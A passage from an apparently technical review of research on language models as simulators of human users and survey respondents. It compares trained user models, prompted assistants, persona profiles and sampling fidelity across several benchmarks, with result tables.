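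Mehri and colleagues tested one matched pair that did write messages, the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. When the models played WildChat users who wanted help with writing, the base version had a Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users of 0.557 and the tuned version 0.609, where lower is closer. The largest tuned model they tested from the same family, with 122 billion parameters, scored 0.579. So on this task, skipping assistant training helped more than making the model 30 times larger. Mehri and colleagues call the result preliminary, which is appropriate for one pair and one task. GPT-5.4, which is also an assistant, did better than both 4B versions, with 0.479.

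### Training a model to be the user

Naous and colleagues trained models specifically to play the user. They started with 478,498 English WildChat conversations and removed near-duplicates, many of which came from prompt templates people had pasted in (one template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations). Of the 384,336 conversations that remained, they used 343,951 for training. They put all of each person's conversations in the same data split, so the training data included none from the test users.

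GPT-4o wrote a short summary of the user's goal in each conversation. The researchers then flipped the dialogue. From a conversation with three user messages, they made four training examples:

1. Given the goal, write the first message.
2. Given the goal and the conversation so far, write the second message.
3. Do the same for the third message.
4. After the assistant's last reply, produce a special marker that ends the conversation.

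They trained two Llama base models this way, producing UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b. Training the larger one took 227 hours on four graphics cards, which is little compute by the standards of the field. For comparison, they prompted four assistants to play users. The prompt, which they had picked as the best of several versions, described users who make typos, are lazy about typing and reveal things gradually.

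Six tests followed. *Variety* measures how little vocabulary the opening messages share. *Copying* is the share of a simulator's words that come from its stated goal, so lower is better. *Ending* is the F1 score for stopping where the real user stopped. *Naturalness* is an AI-text detector's average confidence that a person wrote the opening message.

The last two tests check whether the assistant can divert the simulator from the user's role or goal. In the *role* test, after the user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator passes if it doesn't give one. In the *goal* test, the assistant says it can't answer and suggests a different topic, and the simulator passes if it sticks to its question.

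| Simulator | Variety | Copying | Ending | Naturalness | Role | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 81.4 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 77.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 81.3 | 24.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 63.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 38.9 | 71.0 |
| UserLM-1b | 90.9 | 3.1 | 56.8 | 79.0 | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6 | 2.7 | 63.5 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
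| Real users | 94.0 | 1.7 | – | 90.2 | – | – |

The naturalness scores are the most striking. The detector rated real messages about 90% likely to be written by people, those from the UserLM models about 80%, and those from the prompted assistants between 0 and 3%, even though the assistants were told to type lazily. The UserLM scores may be too high, because detectors focus on the style of assistants, as Naous and colleagues note, and this one could miss other kinds of fault. USP-8b, a simulator that another team trained on a different collection of chats, scored nearly as high (77.73), so the result isn't specific to one training set.

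The role test gives the clearest sign of assistant habits in a simulated user. When GPT-4o played someone who needed help with a question and the assistant asked it for the answer, GPT-4o gave one about 61% of the time. A real person might also guess or take up an interesting suggestion, so perfect scores on the role and goal tests may not be realistic. Naous and colleagues have no human results for these two tests.

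### Are better assistants worse users?

The claim that better assistants make worse simulators rests mainly on comparisons within two pairs of prompted models. Naous and colleagues write that the larger Llama model beats the smaller on one of the six tests, and that GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini on two. By their unrounded scores, the larger Llama and GPT-4o each win three. They may have ignored trivial wins, such as the larger Llama's 3.51 against 3.47 for ending conversations, but its loss on variety, by 81.31 to 81.36, is just as trivial. Without the near-ties, that model has one win and two losses, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

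A better assistant can be much worse at particular parts of simulating a user. GPT-4o stayed in its role less than half as often as GPT-4o-mini and almost never ended a conversation.

The Llama models also differ in training as well as size, because the 1-billion-parameter model comes from the Llama 3.2 release and the 8-billion-parameter one from Llama 3. The same problem affects the two UserLMs, which the researchers built on base models from those releases. UserLM-8b beat UserLM-1b on all six tests, by 0.4 to 6.7 points. This comparison of only two sizes is the main evidence that scale helps a model trained to be a user.

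Perplexity on real users' messages (lower is better) complicates the claim further. In all these results the model also received the user's goal:

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b, base | 29.09 | 53.54 |
| Llama3-8b, base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama3.2-1b, instruction-tuned | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| Llama3-8b, instruction-tuned | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

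Naous and colleagues point out that the larger instruction-tuned model predicts users worse than the smaller one. On WildChat, though, the larger base model is also worse than the smaller one, and neither base model has had assistant training. The difference between the two releases could therefore explain some of the reversal.

Both tuned models predict users better than their base versions do, which is harder to reconcile with the third view. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, perplexity on PRISM is 36.29 for the tuned model and 40.86 for the base model. If assistant training simply erased what a model knew about users, the base model should predict them better. A plausible explanation is that the tuned models are used to text laid out as a chat, and this familiarity outweighs whatever they have lost.

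Another of Naous and colleagues' experiments supports that explanation. They repeated the user training but started from the tuned models, so that every simulator had learned the chat format from the same conversations. This time, the simulators built from base models did better overall. Starting from the tuned 8-billion-parameter model lowered naturalness from 80 to 57 and more than tripled copying, from 2.7% to 8.9%, though it slightly improved the role and goal scores. This is the best evidence that assistant training hinders user simulation, because only the starting model differed, and training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations didn't remove its effect.

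In the same experiment, the larger of the simulators that started as assistants had a worse perplexity on PRISM than the smaller (27.25 against 18.45), whereas among those that started as base models the larger did better. The third view predicts this pattern, though the comparison is again between two Llama releases. But the larger assistant-based simulator did better on four of the six tests, so the pattern doesn't hold for every measure.

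Results from newer models weaken the strong version of the claim. Mehri and colleagues compared prompted assistants within the same family and found that the larger Gemma and OpenAI models came closer to real WildChat users than the smaller ones. In their discussion, Naous and colleagues say only that stronger assistants are "not necessarily better user simulators". The evidence supports this weaker claim, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues concluded from τ-bench.

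### A harder user to help

Naous and colleagues also measured how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's results. With GPT-4o as the assistant, they ran ten conversations on each of 65 maths word problems and short Python programming tasks. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, 73.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

UserLM-8b was much less predictable than GPT-4o. It repeated necessary information in 54.3% of conversations, compared with 9.4% for GPT-4o, and added its own requirements in 43.8%, compared with 1.1%. The added requirements included names for functions and bans on built-in commands. For a given task, UserLM-8b's conversations varied from about two to seven turns, while GPT-4o's nearly always took four or five.

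The researchers attribute the lower score to more realistic users. That probably explains some of the drop, but the results for the two kinds of task suggest a simpler cause, which is that UserLM-8b left out information the assistant needed. In maths, where most of the drop occurred, GPT-4o as the user revealed 97.1% of the information in the problems, and UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5%. Every piece was necessary to solve them, and the assistant's score fell from 85% to 46%. In programming, where the two simulators revealed similar amounts (79.1% and 76.6%), the score fell only from 70% to 63%.

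The set-up also made UserLM-8b a more difficult user than it would otherwise have been. Naous and colleagues discarded any message of more than 25 words and had the model write another, because longer messages tended to give away the whole problem. They also prevented it from ending the conversation or repeating itself word for word, and blocked a few common opening words. They say these rules compensate for a small model's noisy output and let them study requests that unfold over several turns. But many real people would paste in the entire maths problem. Nobody had people attempt the same 65 tasks, so it is unknown whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the result with real users.

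### Conflicting verdicts on UserLM-8b

Other researchers have since tested UserLM-8b and found very different results. In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues gave it a User-Sim Index of 62.0, well below the best prompted model's 76.0 and below the 69.5 scored by Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Its communication style scored 30.8, no better than GPT-4o's 31.5. It used words expressing certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It did well on reactions to errors, scoring 80.0, but that is the least reliable part of the index.

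Zhou and colleagues blame weak instruction-following, which is probably right for UserLM-8b. A τ-bench customer has a detailed script, but UserLM-8b learned from brief summaries of what someone wanted and had no general training in following instructions. It also learned from people chatting with ChatGPT, who may not write as airline customers do. Its high score on Naous and colleagues' role test is consistent with weak instruction-following, because that test checked only whether the model answered its own quiz question.

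Mehri and colleagues' results were far more favourable to UserLM-8b. Of the 24 simulators they compared with WildChat users, it came closest on writing, with a divergence of 0.411 against 0.466 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best prompted model. On coding it came seventh, with 0.349. They report that the two trained simulators stood out most in communication style and in what each message does, such as informing or thanking.

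Mehri and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat. They drew their test conversations from Naous and colleagues' cleaned version of that dataset, and about 90% of that version was training data. Even if the model remembered no particular conversation, it had learned the habits of these users and the format of the goals. A developer with a large archive of customer chats could give a simulator the same advantage, but UserLM-8b's score doesn't show how well it would simulate users it hasn't learned from.

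Overlap may not fully explain the contrast, because another trained simulator shows it too. HumanLM-opinion had the lowest index of all 31 models on τ-bench, at 46.9. On Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations its divergence was 0.247, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and they report no overlap with its training data. Mehri and colleagues give the simulator a loose goal and check whether its behaviour is distributed like real users', while a τ-bench customer must also get the details of a script right. Training on users seems to help a simulator match the distribution of real behaviour, while assistant training seems to help it get the script right.

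UserLM-8b also behaves unlike the prompted models, with the highest average divergence from the other simulators, which makes it useful in combination with them. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between UserLM-8b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for each coding conversation, the divergence from real users was 0.309, lower than for either alone (0.349 and 0.343).

A larger trained simulator might combine realistic behaviour with the ability to follow a script. Naous and colleagues expect more parameters and data to improve their models and make the rules about message length and repetition unnecessary. They trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so their experiments did not test that prediction.

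## Predicting a population's answers versus speaking as its members

Most of the evidence that stronger models simulate people better comes from asking them what share of a population would give each answer, while most of the evidence against comes from having them play one person at a time. These results conflict only if a model that can predict those shares can also reproduce them by answering as individual members of the population.

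Suppose 60% of a population agrees with a statement, and a model estimates that figure exactly. A developer then prompts the model 100 times to answer as a randomly chosen member of that population, and 97 of the answers are "agree". The estimate is correct, but the simulated population has a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.37 from the real one. Each "agree" is reasonable on its own, because it is the best guess about any one member, but the model gives that answer too often to match the population.

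Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, report a very similar result for GPT-4o. They told it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction clearly affected its answers. It also described the 70/30 split correctly when asked. Developers can make a model's choices more random by raising its temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities. But GPT-4o's odds of answering A were about 2.5 million to one, so restoring the 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

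The same thing happens with real opinions. On 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, GPT-4o's stated percentages had an average TVD of 0.22 from the public's answers. When it answered as 100 different personas, the TVD was 0.46. In a test that repeated each of 100 pairs of persona and question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57 of the pairs. A real person asked the same question 50 times would mostly repeat themselves too. But these personas consisted of only six attributes, such as age, income and party, and real people who share all six still disagree with one another.

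Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already reported this gap between describing and sampling in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They had models predict how groups such as Democrats or women would answer opinion questions and rate books. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average. When it wrote out a string of 30 answers, the error was 0.278. Its probabilities for the answer options, which determine what it says in a single reply, were off by 0.550, more than the 0.363 error from giving every option an equal share.

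Meister and colleagues measured the gap by how much larger a model's error was for its 30 answers than for its stated percentages. The gap was larger for the stronger model in each family, rising from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 21% for GPT-4, and from 21% for Anthropic's Haiku to 44% for Opus. GPT-4's 30 answers were still more accurate than GPT-3.5's, and its gap was larger because its stated percentages had improved even more. Opus's 30 answers, however, were slightly worse than Haiku's.

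A string of 30 answers is also an odd test of emulation, because the model can see its earlier answers and choose later ones to balance them. Jang, Kim and Lee found that GPT-4o's lists of 20 answers had the right proportions but came in almost the same order every time, so the model was following a pattern rather than drawing at random. A simulated customer can't balance its answers against those of other simulated customers, because it doesn't see their conversations.

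### The same models at both tasks

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared emulation and estimation directly, using three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They used 59 four-option questions about economic matters from a 2019 Pew survey. The models had to match the answers of the American public as a whole and of six groups within it: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

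For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in free text, from prompts that left out the answer options. Base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just stated an attribute, such as being a Democrat. Tuned models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. A judge model matched each answer to one of the four options, and its choices agreed with a human annotator's 74% of the time. For estimation, the prompts included the options, and the models stated the percentages.

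The table gives the average TVD from the real answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Estimation | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 7B, tuned | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 32B, tuned | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | – |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.271 |

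The base model was better at emulation in every pair, by a wide margin. The tuned model was better at estimation in two pairs, and the two 7B models practically tied at it. Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best estimator, but the researchers didn't test it at emulation, so its estimation score is weak evidence of how well it would play a respondent.

The base models' emulation was better than the tuned models', but still not good. By TVD, they did about as well as a baseline that gives every option an equal share, and beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, which treats answering "somewhat" instead of "very" as a smaller error than answering "not at all". Some of their error is unavoidable, since even a perfect emulator would have a TVD of around 0.07 with this many answers per question.

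A developer who only needs the poll result should therefore usually ask a tuned model to estimate it. The tuned Olmo 32B's estimates were closer to the public's answers than any base model's results from either method.

This comparison is weaker because the prompts differed, and an interview transcript may draw out more varied answers than an instruction. Jang, Kim and Lee removed that problem in a simpler test, where models sampled from distributions given in the prompt. They kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes that instruction tuning had made to Qwen2.5-7B. The average error rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them. In OLMo 2, another model family, the error grew after each stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.442. This is strong evidence that tuning itself makes models worse at sampling, at least at this size.

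### Shrunken and exaggerated groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the TVD between every pair of emulated groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, and compared it with the TVD between the same groups in the survey. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, and tuned models roughly doubled them. If 20% of people in one group would have to change their answers to match another group, the figure would be about 14% in a base model's emulation and about 40% in a tuned model's.

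They link the exaggeration to stereotyping, which is plausible, but a model that always picks the likeliest answer would also exaggerate differences. Suppose 55% of one group agrees with a statement and 45% of another does. The model would have everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. If most people in both groups gave the same answer, the model would erase the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the problem is how tuned models play characters or simply a loss of variety.

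The 70% figure probably overstates the base models' performance. With about 80 usable answers per question, chance alone would make two samples from the same group differ by about 0.10, so the emulated groups look further apart than they are.

The base models were generally better at reproducing which groups were far apart and which were close. But for Olmo 32B the two versions did about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.61 for the base model and 0.59 for the tuned one. So the tuned model reproduced the arrangement of the groups fairly well, but overstated the distances between them.

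### Does the gap grow with size?

A larger assistant may sometimes be better at estimation but worse at emulation. In the table, estimation error fell from 0.285 for the tuned Olmo 7B to 0.185 for the tuned Olmo 32B, while emulation error rose from 0.372 to 0.427, so a developer who chose between these two by estimation error would pick the worse emulator.

This result is only suggestive, because it compares just two model sizes, from slightly different releases (Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1). Emulation error also rose between the two base models, from 0.248 to 0.274, so tuning can't explain the whole increase. More than a third of the tuned models' increase came from the one condition that named no group. The prompt for that condition required responses reflecting "the full range of American opinion" but also a single participant's answer, and one reply can't do both. For very liberal and high-income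 respondents, emulation error hardly changed.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers more models, including much stronger ones. It compares models' choices in economic games with those of real players, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models predicted how players would choose, the average error was 12.2 for Qwen3-4B and 8.9 for Claude Opus 5. When they played the games themselves many times, the errors were almost the same, at 26.9 and 26.7, even though Claude Opus 5 is a far more capable model in general.

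One of the games shows why. The player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else, and people vary widely in what they give. All nine proprietary models had exactly the same error, 25.8, almost certainly because each made the same choice every time, probably an even split.

Stronger models did emulate better on a personality questionnaire. Given a person's demographics, Qwen3-4B's emulated answers were off by 1.14 points on a five-point scale and Claude Opus 5's by 0.73. When the prompt included the person's answers to the other 49 questions, the errors were 0.66 and 0.34. In that test, 12 of the 13 general-purpose models that did both tasks emulated better than they estimated, the exception being Qwen3-4B. With so much information about each person, the variety can come from the people, and the model no longer has to supply it by chance. (It is a generous test, since few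 developers know 49 things about each simulated customer.)

Across all nine tasks, models that estimated well also tended to emulate well, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the two. But Centaur-70B, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, came second at emulation and last at estimation, the reverse of the usual pattern for assistants. This makes it hard to argue that one skill simply follows from the other.

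### The newest models and a possible repair

The problem persists in models from late 2026. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol answer policy questions as 640 Korean personas. On a question about work and family, every persona chose a position that 61% of respondents chose in the national survey. Across eight questions, the personas' answers differed from the survey figures by an average of 31 percentage points. When GPT-6 Sol estimated the results of new polls for Bang and colleagues, it was typically off by only about 10 points. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ.

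The personas also varied less within groups than real respondents did. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same way. The other five models in the study, including Claude Haiku 5.5, did not do much better on the overall results, missing by 23 to 31 points.

Progress on random sampling has been uneven. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that larger and newer models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, still failed to pick evenly from the digits 0 to 9. Jang, Kim and Lee's results are slightly more encouraging. The average error on five target distributions was 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for GPT-5.4, but still 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

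Training can fix part of this. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, rewarded a small tuned model for answers it had been giving too rarely and penalised it for answers it had been giving too often. This took one to three hours on a single graphics card. On opinion questions where the prompt gave the percentages, the training removed at least 80% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would have. When the model had to infer the percentages, for instance from the respondent's country, the training removed 56 to 69% of that error. The trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also sampled more accurately than an 8-billion-parameter model without this training.

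This counts against the idea that assistant training permanently destroys the ability to emulate. It also suggests that developers who want varied respondents should train for variety instead of waiting for larger models. But Arabi and colleagues tested only short answers from a fixed list and left free text for later work.

### How much this explains about conversation

This distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict between the surveys and the customer-service tests. For SimBench, Hu and colleagues scored tuned models on the percentages they stated, while a model playing a customer in τ-bench has to speak as that customer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score on SimBench, but the second-lowest of 18 proprietary models when Zhou and colleagues had it play τ-bench customers.

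This distinction doesn't explain every result. Mehri and colleagues found that, within several model families, larger assistants simulated real WildChat users more closely. Simulating those users is emulation, so tuned models can get better at emulation with size. Ziems and colleagues' base models also improved with compute. They were scored on the probabilities they assigned to people's answers, which is much closer to emulation than to estimation.

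Conversation also differs from a survey in ways unrelated to random sampling. Grief-Albert and colleagues' judge treats "not great" and three courteous sentences about household finances as the same answer, whereas a τ-bench agent has to deal with the difference. A model could reproduce a population's mix of opinions exactly and still play customers who are far too wordy and polite.

Assistants may also lack accurate information about how real customers type. None of these studies had GPT-4o estimate what share of customers' messages contain three words or fewer. If it estimated about 29%, the true figure among Zhou and colleagues' participants, its failure to write short messages would resemble its failure with the 70/30 split. If it estimated 2%, it would also lack the right information, and better sampling wouldn't help.

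As a workaround for surveys, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and an ordinary program draw the answers. The lamp shop could set the mix of its customers' opening messages the same way, but every later message depends on what the agent says. The shop would need new percentages for every situation and would have to think of all the relevant categories in advance. If the program drew each message's style separately, a customer might also be curt in one message and effusive in the next.

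A better test would give both tasks, with the same questions, to base and tuned versions of models of many sizes. It would need to include the base versions of the strongest models, which companies don't release, so only those companies could currently run the full test. If emulation kept improving with size in the base models but stalled in the tuned ones, assistant training would be the likely obstacle. If it stalled in both, making models larger would be unlikely to help even developers willing to use base models. The same models should also play users in whole conversations, since nobody has shown that good survey emulation carries over to them.

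## Whether prompts and profiles can close the gap

If a model has learned how customers type but doesn't write that way, better instructions may be enough. Most of the simulators compared so far were given a short prompt with the customer's goal and a few words about their character, which left the assistant model to fill in the rest. Some researchers therefore try to describe users better, while others think no description will be enough and train the simulator instead. Anyone can write a prompt for the strongest available model, but training usually requires a smaller open model and an archive of real conversations.

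Profiles of real people have a clear advantage over a general instruction because they supply the variety found among users. If the lamp shop told its simulator to be terse, every simulated customer would be terse, which is as wrong as every customer being polite. If it instead drew a different real customer's profile for each conversation, about half the profiles would describe people who write in fragments, and the model would only have to follow the profile it was given.

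### Profiles taken from real users

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 such profiles from WildChat. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands for a simulator, each with examples from the person's messages. One command is to ask for more examples when unsatisfied, and the accompanying quotation, "share 10 more", shows how far to take the habit. Each profile also includes what GPT-4o could find or infer about the person's age, education and occupation.

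To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 600 real conversations. GPT-4o then played the user twice, once with only this summary and once with the profile as well. It also judged whether the simulated user matched the real one on each of five aspects. The table shows the percentage of matches.

| Aspect | Task only | Task and profile |
|---|---|---|
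| Personality and mood | 7.2 | 39.0 |
| Writing style | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| How the user shares information | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| Pacing | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 45.3 |

The average understates the gain because technical knowledge matched almost every time even without the profiles. On the other four aspects, the profiles raised the match rate from 6.9% to 33.3%, but two-thirds of comparisons still failed. Writing style remained the hardest aspect, even though GPT-4o had instructions in its prompt not to clean up the user's writing.

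A real student asked for civics questions in a lower-case message with "u" for "you". Simulating the student without a profile, GPT-4o opened with "Hi there!" and a full sentence about the roles of government. With the profile, it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things the government does", which is much closer to the real message.

A profile can also lead the simulator to copy the wrong features of a user's text. Another user's text was full of "hmm" and repeated words, so the simulator put "hmm" into its request for help. But this user seems to have pasted in a transcript of a spoken answer to have it revised, so the hesitations probably don't reflect how they write to a chatbot.

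The test is easier than it looks, because many profiles drew on the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues removed that conversation's quotations from the profiles but kept the commands based on it. In 150 of the 600 cases, the person had only one conversation, so every command about their style came from the conversation being tested. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how well a simulator can re-enact a user from a description than of how well it can predict that user's behavior in a new conversation. There is also no figure for how often the judge would match two real conversations by the same person, so it is unclear how far 45.3% is from the best possible score.

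GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do much better on this test. In *MIMESIS*, Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6 for whole conversations on the same five-part comparison. The judge and other settings could differ between the two scores, but a 35-point gap is hard to explain that way alone. This is the best evidence in favor of prompting, because it suggests that much of GPT-4o's shortfall was probably due to the model rather than to prompting itself. The trained MIMESIS-9B still did better, with 94.0, and its lead was largest in how users share information (91.3 against 69.5) and in pacing (91.2 against 72.5).

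### Directions that backfire

Developers more often write the directions themselves. Some of τ-bench's customer instructions include lines such as "You are extremely distraught", and Zhu and colleagues found that models respond to them very differently. Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. With such lines, GPT-5-mini's average message length rose from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustrated words from 2.1% to 16.7%, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changed.

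The researchers call this *directive amplification*. It makes a test's difficulty depend on which model plays the customer. When they removed the directions, a GPT-4.1 agent's success rate in the shop rose with all six simulators, including from 60.5% to 77.2% with GPT-4o as the customer.

They then gave the simulators randomly chosen WildChat profiles instead. Compared with customers who had no character, success fell by an average of 3.2 points at the airline and 3.5 in the shop. Zhu and colleagues regard the drop as realistic friction. In one case, a terse customer told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without repeating which ones, as real customers sometimes do, and the agent cancelled four instead of two.

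In the shop, though, most of the average drop comes from one simulator, gpt-oss-20b, with which success fell by 15.5 points. Without it, the average drop is about 1 point. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to this model ignoring its system messages, which contained the profile, but a model that ignores a profile shouldn't behave differently because of it. They also didn't compare the simulators with people on these tasks, so the drop isn't evidence that the success rate became more accurate.

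Zhou and colleagues, who compared simulated users with real people, wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini to correct the faults they had found. They told the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. With this prompt, the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
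|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in first two messages (%) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Messages asking for clarification (%) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncertain messages (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Messages with a dash (%) | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotional messages (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes of plan (%) | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

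The results in the first three rows improved. Uncertainty had been nearly right, but it doubled because the prompt asked for it. The prompt also asked for frustration, but emotional messages became rarer.

Most of the fall in the index comes from the error-reaction score, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and is the least trustworthy part. The average of the other parts fell only from 70.4 to 67.5. The worse calibration is more troubling because that measure doesn't depend on counting words.

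This test used one prompt, written once, for one fairly small model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out closing the gap with prompting. It does show that a list of known faults isn't a good prompt. The prompt included an instruction to express uncertainty but didn't specify how much, and it left out both the target rate of 6% and the model's existing rate of 7%.

### Real messages as examples

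Examples can convey amounts that instructions leave out. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations from a Chinese AI assistant. Simulators took over partway through 150 real conversations. Each received a seven-entry profile of the user, with details such as age group, schooling and how often the person rates replies. In a second condition, a search program also supplied three real messages that users had sent after similar replies from the assistant, chosen from a pool of 135,915. These messages could come from any user, so they showed how people in general respond at such a moment.

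The examples brought the simulated messages closer in meaning to the real ones for 11 of 12 models, and reduced the overall divergence from real users for 9 of 12. The gains were small. The largest reduction in divergence was 0.031, from 0.209, for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model whose messages moved further from the real ones in meaning, with similarity falling from 0.570 to 0.455.

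Besides writing users' messages, the simulators had to produce feedback such as disliking a reply or asking for a new one. The examples hardly helped with this. On each of three measures, they helped only three of the ten models with complete results, and the average got slightly worse.

Differences between models were much larger than the effect of adding examples. GPT-5.2 repeated itself far more than real users did, by 0.184 on the researchers' measure without examples and 0.186 with them. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated itself almost exactly as much as real users in both conditions. Hunyuan-3, from the company behind the assistant, had the most realistic style with or without examples. A developer who uses prompts would therefore gain more from testing several models than from adding examples to the first one.

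The profiles did change behaviour, perhaps too much. When Hong and colleagues used their simulator to test assistants, simulated users described as silent gave explicit feedback in 7.8% of conversations, while those described as lenient or expressive gave it in more than 97%. Real people who like giving feedback surely don't give it in nearly every conversation. This looks like another case of directive amplification, this time with profiles taken from real data.

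### Better descriptions for the same simulator

A middle course is to leave the simulator unchanged and train a second model to write the user descriptions. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a real conversation and writes two short texts, one on what the user wanted and one on how the user behaves. GPT-5.4 mini then plays the user from these texts, and also rates from 1 to 10 how closely the simulated user resembles the real one.

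The descriptions can be improved by trial and error. After a simulated conversation, a judge compares it with the real one and lists what the description missed, and the writer revises the description. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write the revised description from the real conversation alone.

| Who wrote the description | Fidelity (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.41 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.79 |
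| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after one round of feedback | 4.93 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the revisions | 4.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after ten rounds of feedback | 6.10 |

GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, scored only 0.49 points higher than the untrained 4B model, while training raised the 4B model's score by 1.54. Greater capability evidently isn't enough for a model to identify which details a simulator needs. The ten rounds of feedback nearly doubled the score without changing any model's weights, so the simulator could already do much better when given the right text.

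The trained descriptions were longer, at 210 words instead of 163, and more concrete. They replaced phrases such as "goal-oriented" with details a simulator can act on. They also stated what the user doesn't do, for example that the user adds requirements one at a time and never lists them all at the start. That helps because an assistant lists them all by default.

As with the WildChat profiles, the writer of each description had seen the conversation that the simulator was trying to reproduce. Mehri and colleagues therefore also took 147 people with at least two conversations each and used a description of their behaviour in one to simulate the other. This worked modestly better than using a stranger's description, but much worse than using a description from the target conversation itself. A stranger's description was still much better than none. So a large part of the benefit comes from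 describing how some real user behaves, which stops the simulator from acting like an assistant, and a smaller part comes from describing the particular user.

That may be enough for testing an agent, because a developer usually needs a realistic crowd more than a faithful copy of one person. When the simulator was given only the task, the simulated crowd's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real users was 0.389. Adding the untrained model's descriptions of behaviour reduced it to 0.315, and using the trained model's descriptions instead reduced it to 0.273. Even a perfect simulation would score well above zero, because the researchers sorted only 700 real and 700 simulated conversations into 500 groups. Two samples of that size from the same population would differ by roughly 0.2 if the groups were equally common. The trained descriptions may therefore have closed a larger share of the real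 gap than the drop from 0.389 to 0.273 implies.

### Changing the weights

Zerhoudi and colleagues make the strongest case against prompting with their AutoSim simulator, because they tried both approaches on the same task. In conversational search, their default simulator's messages averaged 37.5 words while real users' messages averaged 12.8, and a classifier could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.88.

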